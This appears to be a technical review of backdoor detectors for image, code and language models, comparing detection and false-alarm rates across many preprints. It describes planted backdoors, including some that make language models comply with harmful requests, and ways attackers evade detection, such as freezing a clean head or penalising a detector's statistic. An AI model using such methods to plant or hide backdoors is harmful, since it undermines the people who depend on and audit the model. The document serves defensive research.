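Adaptive-patch and LOTUS are patch attacks designed to be hard to detect. Adaptive-patch brings the latent features of triggered images close to those of clean ones, while LOTUS uses several triggers. Yu and colleagues trained 44 models with each attack.

| Detector | Adaptive-patch detected | LOTUS detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQ | 43 of 44 | 6 of 44 | 2 of 88 |
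| MM-BD | 5 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 10 of 88 |
| BARBIE | 43 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 41 of 88 |
| HTell | 44 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 3 of 88 |

DQ works against Adaptive-patch, which shows that a backdoor can raise the target's average weight even when the triggered features are close to clean ones. This follows from the accumulation argument, because the target row gains the ordinary features of the mislabelled pictures even if the trigger itself shifts the features only slightly.

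The same argument makes it puzzling that DQ detected only 4 of the 22 ResNet-18 models with LOTUS, when it detected nearly all the ResNet-18 models with ordinary patches. Yu and colleagues attribute the LOTUS result to the complex changes that several triggers cause in the features, but the use of several triggers can't by itself explain it. An average adds up its contributions, so if the features are non-negative, four triggers that each supply a quarter of the poisoned pictures should raise the average about as much as one trigger that supplies them all.

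The training recipe may partly explain why the signature changes, because Yu and colleagues used each attack's own default settings here. On CIFAR-10, DQ detected all ten VGG16 models with Adaptive-patch but only 1 of the 32 with ordinary patches, which may reflect this difference in recipe. So the architecture and dataset together don't determine whether the average weight rises, and a table of "good" and "bad" architectures for DQ would mislead anyone whose models had a different attack or recipe.

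### Why an all-to-all attack may leave no peak

HTell's standard rule needs one class to stand out, and an all-to-all attack gives no reason to expect that.

With a linear head, there is also a reason why the backbone must do much of the work. The argument isn't in either preprint, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose the trigger adds the same shift δ to the feature of every picture. It then changes the logit of class i by the same amount, cᵢ = wᵢ · δ, whatever the picture shows. With three classes, an attack that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1 needs

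c₂ − c₁ > L₁, c₃ − c₂ > L₂, c₁ − c₃ > L₃

where L₁ is the lead of class 1 over class 2 on a clean picture of class 1, and L₂ and L₃ are the corresponding leads for the other classes. The left-hand sides add up to zero, but the leads are all positive, so the three conditions can't all hold. The same is true of a loop of any length.

The backbone therefore has to shift the features of different classes in different ways, for example by giving a triggered stop sign features like those of a speed-limit sign. A clean head could then complete the attack unchanged.

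A clean-label attack may leave no peak either, because the target row gains no features from other classes. LC, one of the four clean-label attacks that Yu and colleagues tested, also changes pictures so that their features in the middle of the network resemble the target's average features.

### Comparing the whole response profile

For all-to-all and clean-label attacks, Yu and colleagues use a variant called HTell-SIM. It calculates the cosine similarity between the list of all the classes' responses and the average list for clean models, as DFBScanner does with its class scores.

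Suppose the clean average is 0.1 for each of ten classes. A clean model with five classes at 0.11 and five at 0.09 has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to that average. A suspect model with five at 0.15 and five at 0.05 has a similarity of 0.894. None of the suspect's classes reaches 0.179, the threshold HTell used for one set of ten-class heads, but its profile clearly differs from the clean average.

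The rule printed in the preprint raises an alarm when the cosine is above the threshold. This would flag the clean model in the example and pass the suspect. The direction of the inequality is presumably a misprint, since DFBScanner flags a cosine below its threshold.

The table gives the totals for HTell-SIM, BARBIE and DQ-SIM, a version of DQ that also compares whole profiles. The all-to-all models cover seven architectures and ten attacks, but the clean-label models are all ResNet-18.

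| Detector | All-to-all detected | Clean flagged, all-to-all test | Clean-label detected | Clean flagged, clean-label test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell-SIM | 693 of 700 | 8 of 210 | 86 of 88 | 3 of 30 |
| BARBIE | 592 of 700 | 120 of 210 | 85 of 88 | 9 of 30 |
| DQ-SIM | 550 of 700 | 66 of 210 | 59 of 88 | 8 of 30 |

HTell-SIM raised 3 false alarms on 30 clean models in the clean-label test, so the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is wide, from about 2% to 27%. Yu and colleagues don't report how the standard rule performed on either kind of attack, so we can't tell how many of these models lacked a peak.

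The all-to-all result is surprisingly good for an attack that could leave the head unchanged. Perhaps training on poisoned data usually alters the head even when the attack doesn't require it. Yu and colleagues write that any change to the dataset or the training process may alter the model's decision space. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a tenth of the training pictures are mislabelled, while the clean models' training data has no such labels. HTell-SIM could therefore be reacting to mislabelled data in general rather than backdoors specifically.

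Training clean models with 10% of their labels randomly wrong, and no trigger, would show whether wrong labels alone can cause a detection. If HTell-SIM flagged these models, it would also raise false alarms on other backdoor-free models trained on noisy data. Wrong labels can't explain the detections of clean-label attacks, since those attacks leave the labels correct.

DFBScanner detected all-to-all models perfectly using the settings chosen for all-to-one attacks, so its profile comparison didn't need examples of the new attack. The doubt about mislabelled data also applies to this result.

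### Backdoors added to finished models

When an attacker adds a backdoor by editing a clean, trained network, the two versions differ only in the edited weights, so a detector can't be reacting to mislabelled training data.

Yu and colleagues tested two bit-flip attacks, TBT and HPT, on networks with 8-bit integer weights. HTell detected 39 of the 40 backdoored models and DFBScanner detected all 40, with no false alarms on 20 clean models. DQ detected 24 of the 40.

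These attacks concentrate on the final layer because changing it takes the fewest flips, so a detector that examines that layer is well suited to finding them. The number format helps explain why the average weight is a poor guide. In the usual signed 8-bit format, flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123 and −5 into 123. The sum of the two weights is still zero, but the sum of their squares rises from 50 to 30,258. Flips in opposite directions therefore cancel in a row's average but increase its length, which is the square root of the sum of squares. In the DFBScanner preprint, Yu and colleagues found that the length alone was enough to identify these backdoors, but the average alone was not.

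DFBA, the attack that edits weights directly, builds a path for the trigger from the input layer to the output. HTell and DFBScanner both detected DFBA models perfectly. DQ detected all 32 ResNet-18 models but only 1 of the 32 VGG16 models, so the architecture matters even when the attack involves no training. This is probably because VGG16 has several fully connected layers, so the path can rely on large weights in the earlier ones.

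### Poisoning rate

If a backdoor's trace builds up from poisoned samples, training on fewer of them should leave a weaker trace. Yu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the eight patches and two target classes, which gives 16 models for each combination of network and poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | HTell, ResNet-18 | HTell, ResNet-34 | HTell, ResNet-50 | DQ, all three | BARBIE, all three | MM-BD, all three |
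|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 32 of 48 | 29 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| 5% | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| 10% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 43 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 16 of 48 |

At 1%, HTell missed 5 of the 48 models and DQ missed 16. Network size made little difference to HTell, although ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to the head and the smaller networks pass 512.

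HTell may lose less than DQ because it responds to more than the average weight. Each mislabelled picture adds to the ordinary features that raise that average, but the trigger has to overcome the clean lead however few pictures the network learned it from. Some of the trigger's contribution may still come from the row's direction, its length or the bias.

Attackers can use poisoning rates well below 1%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) used roughly the lowest rate at which each attack still worked. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1%, or about 50 images. Two recent optimisation-based detectors, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, had previously reported detection rates of 95% and 100% for BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 0.1%, their detection rates were 54% and 72%.

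MM-BD still detected 82% of the BadNets models at a 0.1% poisoning rate, but none of the BppAttack models at 1%. These percentages come from only ten backdoored models per attack, each scanned five times, and the older figures come from other researchers' models. Even so, detection clearly weakens at low poisoning rates, and Yang and colleagues report in an appendix that it recovers at higher ones.

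Attacks on a single source class were also harder to detect. With the WaNet attack at a 5% poisoning rate, MM-BD detected 90% of the models when the trigger worked on every class and none when it worked on only one. The accumulation argument would predict this for the head.

The HTell preprint does not separately test single-source attacks or poisoning rates below 1%. These are probably the most important gaps in its coverage of ordinary data poisoning, because an attacker has reason to choose both. Poisoning fewer images lowers the risk that someone notices them, and a trigger that works only on images from one class is less likely to go off by accident.

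A low poisoning rate doesn't always mean poor detection. *HalluProbe* (2026) tested its detector on a model that handles both images and text. Across six attacks, detection rose quickly at low poisoning rates and then levelled off, over roughly the same range where the attacks became effective. How a low rate affects detection depends on whether the detector responds to the backdoor's behaviour or to a side effect of planting it.

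### How hard the attacker trains

The poisoning rate is one of several settings that determine how strongly a network learns its backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* also varied the learning rate and the length of training, using a language model that sorts sentences into two classes. It compared moderate training with a lighter and a heavier version across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. The lighter and heavier versions were each harder to detect than the moderate one in 12 of the 18 comparisons.

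Light training changes the model less, while heavy training makes it respond to the exact trigger but hardly at all to near matches. Two of the detectors use gradients to search for the trigger, so they get little guidance from a heavily trained model.

The third detector is closer to DFBScanner. It uses summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and standard deviation, and learns from reference models to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. On a hate-speech dataset, a change in training intensity cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%, because heavy training had moved the weights so far that the backdoored models no longer resembled any in the reference set.

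The result shows that a detector can score perfectly under one training recipe and fail completely under another, though it doesn't transfer directly to HTell, which compares the classes within one head. In HTell's main benchmark, Yu and colleagues trained with one optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001, 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and a poisoning rate of 10%. Some of the additional attacks used their own settings, but the preprint never varies the learning rate, optimiser or number of epochs for a fixed attack.

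Differences in training could also affect the scores of clean models. Longer training tends to increase the weights, while a penalty on large weights shrinks them. Larger weights can raise HTell's score without changing any prediction, so a clean model trained for longer could exceed a threshold set on models trained for less time.

Many people also fine-tune a network that someone else trained on a larger dataset. HTell's test on classifiers built from pretrained encoders comes closest to this, but it uses its own thresholds.

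### Random seeds

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds give different networks, because the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) points out that networks with similar accuracy may compute different functions. It compares them by the gap between their logits, which reflects confidence that accuracy does not measure.

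A detector can flag a clean network if one class happens to get an unusually strong response. In the poisoning-rate experiment, Yu and colleagues trained 20 clean models with different seeds for each of three networks. HTell wrongly flagged 1 of the 60 models, DQ 9, BARBIE 18 and MM-BD 25. Of MM-BD's false alarms, 3 were on ResNet-18, 3 on ResNet-34 and 19 on ResNet-50. Different seeds alone are unlikely to explain 19 false alarms in 20 models. A threshold that doesn't suit the larger network seems a more likely explanation.

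Seeds must affect backdoored models as well, but the benchmark can't show by how much. For CIFAR-10, it has 700 backdoored models and 700 combinations of seven architectures, ten attacks and ten target classes, which works out to one model per combination. The other datasets have the same ratio, judging by their counts. If HTell misses a model, the cause could be the attack, the target class or an unlucky seed. Training the same backdoor 20 times with different seeds would separate these explanations and show how many attempts an attacker would need to get a model that passes.

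### Attackers who know the test

A test that examines only the head cannot detect a backdoor that leaves no trace there. When the attacker kept a clean head frozen, HTell detected only 15 of 140 backdoored models (10.7%) on CIFAR-10 and 7 of 140 (5.0%) on GTSRB.

Even these few detections probably aren't evidence of the backdoor. A frozen head responds to the probes exactly as it did when the network was clean, so any detection based on it is a false positive. The 10.7% detection rate is higher than HTell's usual false-positive rate of 2.7% on CIFAR-10, but several backdoored models may share one clean head, so a single false positive would be counted many times. Some networks also have more than one layer in the head, and the attacker may have frozen only the last, leaving the others free to change.

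Probing one block earlier restored detection to about 90% on both datasets, though Yu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this version.

The two May 2026 preprints differ on how much clean accuracy and attack success the attacker loses with a frozen head. The table gives both changes in percentage points, with clean accuracy first. It also includes the other evasion method tested in the preprints, a penalty on differences between the classes.

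| Method and dataset | HTell preprint | DFBScanner preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, CIFAR-10 | −1.36 / −2.16 | −1.44 / −2.74 |
| Penalty, GTSRB | −1.24 / −2.57 | −1.24 / −2.19 |
| Frozen head, CIFAR-10 | −0.19 / +0.49 | −2.73 / −9.38 |
| Frozen head, GTSRB | −0.88 / +0.52 | −2.25 / −7.92 |

The preprints agree closely on the penalty, so a general difference between the experiments is a less likely explanation for their disagreement on the frozen head. The extra architecture in HTell's benchmark can't explain it. If the other six architectures gave the same results in both preprints, the seventh would have to gain about 60 points of attack success on CIFAR-10 to produce HTell's average, but most of these attacks already succeed more than 90% of the time. Until someone explains the difference, a defender should assume that freezing the head reduces attack success by the smaller of the two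 reported amounts.

### What recalibration can repair

Some of these failures occur because the threshold or reference set doesn't match the suspect model. MM-BD's 19 false alarms on ResNet-50 look like one case, and the heavily trained language models are another. Reference models that share the suspect model's architecture and cover a wider range of training recipes should help with both.

A defender can also calibrate a detector on copies of the suspect model. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, fine-tunes some copies on clean data, plants a known backdoor in others, and chooses the settings that find the most known backdoors with a false-positive rate below 10%. The copies share the suspect's architecture and most of its training history. But if the suspect already has a backdoor, the "clean" copies may have it too, and the calibration would count a correct alarm on them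 as a false positive. The method also needs fine-tuning data, which HTell's defender doesn't have.

Some buyers can control how a model is trained. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), the auditor tells the model's provider how to train it, and a provider who departs from those instructions only makes the model easier to flag. This doesn't help anyone who downloads an already trained model.

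A new threshold won't fix a detector that measures the wrong property. When a backdoor lowers the target class's average weight, DQ can flag the model at a lower cut-off, but it will still identify the wrong class as the target. The head contains the information needed to identify the target, but the defender needs a different statistic to find it.

Strong ordinary features can also hide a backdoor's trace. Yang and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, where the highest logit a class can reach on inputs of length 1 equals the length of its row of weights. Suppose the target class's ordinary features give its row a length of 3, and the trigger adds a component of length 2 at right angles to them. The row's length is then √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. If a clean class is very easy to recognise and has a row of length 5, the target isn't an outlier.

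They solve this by allowing only inputs at right angles to the class's own clean features. If a clean class's row consists entirely of those features, its highest logit drops to 0, while the target's is still 2. In a deep network, they approximate this constraint with a penalty during the gradient search, using ten clean pictures per class. Adding the penalty to MM-BD on CIFAR-10 raised detection of BppAttack at a 1% poisoning rate from 0% to 36%, raised detection of the clean-label attack LC from 30% to 76%, and cut false alarms from 14% to 4%. At least some of the original misses therefore came from a trace that was present but hidden, although recovering it took clean pictures and a gradient search.

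A frozen clean head contains no trace of the backdoor, so no threshold, statistic or choice of probes can distinguish it from the same head in a clean network. The defender has to examine the backbone, and even access to every weight may not be enough. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard hardness assumption, that no efficient test can reliably distinguish certain backdoored classifiers from clean ones.

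A detection rate at a single threshold doesn't show whether the threshold is badly placed or the score is uninformative. The area under the ROC curve helps distinguish these cases because it covers every threshold. If it is well above 0.5, a better threshold may be enough, but if it is close to 0.5, the defender needs a different statistic or a different part of the network. Yu and colleagues don't report this area for the earlier-block probes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a real trace in the backbone.

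## Tests beyond image classifiers

The closest case to an ordinary image classifier is one whose backbone and head come from different people.

### New heads on backdoored encoders

The earlier encoder test, in which people train new heads on a backdoored backbone, used two attacks, BadEncoder and DRUPE. Yu and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 images without labels. The table combines the results for traffic signs and house numbers.

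| Detector | BadEncoder detected | DRUPE detected | Clean classifiers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| BARBIE | 57 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| MM-BD | 3 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| DQ | 0 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

To plant the backdoor, the attacker trains the encoder to give triggered pictures nearly the same features as clean pictures of the target class. A new classifier that learns to recognise that class from the features of clean pictures then assigns the triggered pictures to it as well.

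An ordinary head would be enough for this, so it doesn't explain HTell's success. A change in the scale of the clean features, the possibility raised earlier, could explain it. Suppose the backdoored encoder shortens the target class's clean features from length 10 to length 8. To give those features a logit of 6, a linear row pointing in the same direction would need a length of 0.75 instead of 0.6. HTell's Gaussian probes would respond to the longer row. Yu and colleagues don't report the lengths of the features or the weights, so this explanation is untested.

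They also chose HTell's settings using 40 backdoored and 20 clean classifiers from the same experiment. The settings include Gaussian probes, although under their own rule ResNet-18's non-negative features should get uniform ones. If the calibration and test classifiers shared encoders, the threshold may separate backdoored from clean classifiers only for those encoders. A fair test would use encoders left out of the calibration.

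### Object detection and reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues also tried random probes on object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. They used two standard designs, SSD and Faster R-CNN, with backdoors that made the network mislabel an object, report one that wasn't there or miss one that was. They fed noise to the detector's head and counted the valid boxes for each type of object. For reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions by trial and error, they fed noise to the last linear layer and compared the actions' scores.

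In both cases, the responses of clean and backdoored networks differed visibly. But Yu and colleagues give no detection rates, false-positive rates or thresholds, so these trials only suggest that the idea might transfer. The choice of statistic would also need more work, because a backdoor that makes objects disappear, for example, might lower a response instead of raising it.

### No weight signature in code models

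An independent trial of the average-weight test outside vision had a negative result. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, examined language models that classify computer code. They used nine pretrained models from the CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ families. The two tasks were to decide whether a piece of code is safe or vulnerable and whether two pieces do the same thing.

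The attacker poisoned 2% to 5% of the training data. The triggers were renamed variables or "dead" code, such as a check that always passes and so has no effect. When a trigger was present, the models classified vulnerable code as safe, or unrelated pieces of code as equivalent.

Hussain and colleagues plotted the distribution of the final-layer weights for each of the two classes. The signature that Fields and colleagues found in image models would put the target class's curve to the right of the other. They saw no shift like this in any of the 27 backdoored models. The nine models that compared pieces of code are the clearest cases, because their attack success rates were 97% to 100%.

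They then froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier layer, which should have forced the backdoor into the weights they were examining. With renamed variables as the trigger, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on the four models they show, and again there was no clear shift. That rate may overstate the backdoor's effect. When fully trained, the models for this task were only 60% to 64% accurate on ordinary code, so a model could call some triggered code safe by mistake.

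Hussain and colleagues suggest that the trace is hard to see because code models are much larger than the image models in the 2021 study and spread it over more weights. The frozen models count against this explanation, since training could change only one of their layers. The signature was also missing from CodeT5-small, not just from the 770-million-parameter versions of CodeT5+.

They also suggest that code triggers are subtle, so the model needs only small weight changes to learn them. The dead-code results suggest, more specifically, that the backbone had to learn to recognize the trigger. This trigger hardly worked when the pretrained weights were frozen, but it succeeded on 43% to 87% of vulnerable code when the whole model was trained. The pretrained features apparently didn't distinguish dead code well enough for the classifier layer to use. A backdoor that depends on the backbone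 in this way may leave little trace in the final layer.

The sign of the features may also explain the failure. All four families are transformers, the design behind most language models. Their features normally include both positive and negative values, which makes the average weight an unreliable indicator of a backdoor. In the HTell benchmark, the average-weight test also failed on vision transformers.

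### The problem with two classes

Both coding tasks have only two classes, so an outlier test has only two averages to compare. The gap that Dixon's Q measures is then the full range, so Q is always 1, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Z-scores also fail, because two different values always lie exactly one standard deviation from their mean.

Training adds to the problem because the changes to the rows cancel out at every step. If one of two averages rises, the other falls by the same amount, and a clean model can show this pattern too. Gaussian probes don't help either, since a longer row still produces the larger logit on only half of them.

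Hussain and colleagues compared the curves by eye instead of using Q, but this can miss a small shift. Suppose each row has 768 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the averages differ by 0.004. That gap is a fifth of the standard deviation, so it is easy to overlook in a plot, but it is about four times the difference that chance alone would typically produce. Their result therefore rules out only a large shift. A stronger test would compare the two averages in many clean and backdoored models of the same design.

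### Candidate triggers in fixed sentences

*Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents TABDet, a backdoor detector for text models that works across three tasks: classifying sentences, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and labelling names of people and places. Like universal litmus patterns, TABDet gives every suspect model the same inputs and passes the logits to a trained classifier. Its inputs are real phrases, so they don't need to be optimised.

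TABDet inserts each of 62,599 candidate phrases into eight clean sentences, once near the front and once near the end, which makes just over a million inputs per suspect model. It records the model's log-probabilities for each input, which are the logarithms of the softmax outputs. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a clean model gives the correct label of a sentence a log-probability of −0.0001, while a backdoored model gives it −5.9 because the sentence contains the trigger.

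Most candidates have no effect, so an average would hide the few that do. If five candidates each lowered the correct label's log-probability by 6, the average over all 62,599 would fall by only 0.0005. TABDet therefore sorts the values and keeps a histogram and a set of quantiles that are closely spaced at the two extremes. It compresses the results to the same size for every task, so one classifier can learn from all three tasks.

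Lyu and colleagues used 420 models from the TrojAI programme, half for training and half for testing. About half the models in each set had backdoors. The table shows how the AUC depends on the list of candidates.

| Candidate list | Sentence classification | Question answering | Name labelling | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,267 two-word phrases | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 62,599 five-word phrases | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

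Replacing the quantiles and histogram with simple averages lowered the overall AUC to 0.59. Training on all three tasks together also improved detection for sentence classification, where a detector trained on that task alone reached 0.92.

The list doesn't have to contain the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough. In backdoored sentence classifiers, two words from a longer trigger cut accuracy from 97% to 20%, and the whole trigger cut it to 2%. The better list has both more phrases and longer ones, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. No list of phrases would help against a trigger that is a writing style, and Lyu and colleagues say TABDet can't handle such attacks.

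### When the backdoor is a behaviour

A generative language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, its final layer gives a logit to every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model's final layer still has one row of weights per possible output, but there are tens of thousands of rows and the backdoor may not favour any of them. For example, if a trigger makes the model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, it should write "Quito" in reply to one question and "Berlin" in reply to another, so no single token serves as the target class.

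Khilar planted this kind of backdoor in small language models, keeping the table of token vectors frozen during fine-tuning. SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 also use this table as the final layer's weights, so that layer is identical in the clean and backdoored versions and can't contain any trace of the backdoor. Feeding random vectors into it would give identical responses for both versions, as it does for an image classifier with a frozen clean head.

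The defender also has to decide which behaviours count as a backdoor. In a companion post to their work on language-model backdoors, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:". The phrase reliably switches the model's behaviour, as a trigger does, but a detector should not flag it. They conclude that a defender must know which harmful behaviour to look for.

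### Searching for the trigger in ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) test what a defender can achieve with the model's weights and knowledge of the behaviour of concern, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Their benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, write negative text, label harmful prompts as safe, or disparage a particular person.

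The simplest test, a token look-up, needs only forward passes. It adds each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the behaviour. This compares each token with the others, much as HTell compares each class with the others. The look-up takes far more computation than HTell, though, because it generates about 3.6 million replies per model, and for most of the behaviours another model must judge each reply.

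The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 reported combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The abstract gives a more optimistic summary, that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Some misses are understandable because the backdoor barely worked. On the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, the best backdoor for negative text succeeded only 8% of the time. In other cases, too many ordinary tokens had the same effect as the trigger. On one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of random tokens changed the label of harmful prompts to "safe", so even ranking the trigger first would have meant little.

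That case resembles the one HTell looks for, in which almost any probe leads to the target class. The defender may not find the trigger but still has a reason to distrust the model. Hughes and colleagues likewise consider a model suspicious if many different tokens can push it into harmful replies. Without a clean model of the same kind, however, the defender can't be sure how unusual this is. Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10 points, but they measured the shift against matching clean models, which their defender doesn't have.

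The look-up also relied on information that a real defender would lack. Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on the list and inserted every token at the position used in training. A defender could scan a whole vocabulary for a single-token trigger, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases.

Gradient-based methods that optimised a short string to produce the harmful behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

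### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measure how a candidate affects the link between the input and the weights responsible for refusing. They start from B, a number read from the model's internal activations that is high when the model is about to refuse. They then calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input. M describes how a small change in the input alters B's dependence on those weights. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest such effect from an input change of a given size. The score for a candidate c is the ratio

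ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism and make ρ small, while a jailbreak should leave more of the link intact. If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the misleading tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers, but the method section gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the choice of cut-off is unclear. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan based on this kind of score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches. The scan uses second derivatives, which require more computation than ordinary backpropagation.

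### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method starts from ΔW, the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model. For each token k, it calculates

A(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the token at a given layer

where x(k) is the token's typical input to that layer. The defender measures x(k) once on the base model, the original model before anyone fine-tuned it. A large A(k) means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to the token.

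The raw values are misleading because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across pairs of clean models:

z(k) = (A(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose one token has an A of 40, with a clean average of 39 and a standard deviation of 2, while another has an A of 12, with a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The first token's z is 0.5 and the second's is 8, so the second ranks higher despite its smaller A. The method takes each token's highest z over several early layers and reports the token with the largest value, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

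Khilar fixed these rules before creating the final set of triggers. The reported token was part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, which were built from SmolLM2 and GPT-2. All the models had at most half a billion parameters. They learned the same artificial task, answering questions about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's A(k) to the training loss, and the method then failed on both backdoors tested, at all four penalty strengths. The attack still succeeded every time, and clean accuracy didn't change. The trigger was still the top token in at least one layer of all eight models, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

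### Reference models and scale

The methods for language models differ in how much the defender needs before scanning a suspect.

| Method | What the defender needs | Runs the suspect | Uses gradients through the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABDet (Lyu and colleagues) | 210 labelled models, 102 of them backdoored, and a list of phrases | Yes | No |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | The behaviour to look for, test prompts and a list of tokens | Yes | No |
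| Curvature score (Hughes and colleagues) | The same, plus a way to read the behaviour from activations | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned weights (Khilar) | The base model and six clean fine-tuned versions of it | No | No |

Five of the six clean versions in the last row are for estimating the normal range, and the sixth is the reference. None of the six has to share the suspect's task, which makes them easier to obtain than a set of backdoored models.

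Khilar also reviews detectors for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to large models to fine-tune them with less compute. One detector separates clean and backdoored adapters perfectly, but it needs 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model. In another study that Khilar cites, the AUC of a detector that uses only weights fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and thresholds set at one size didn't work at the other.
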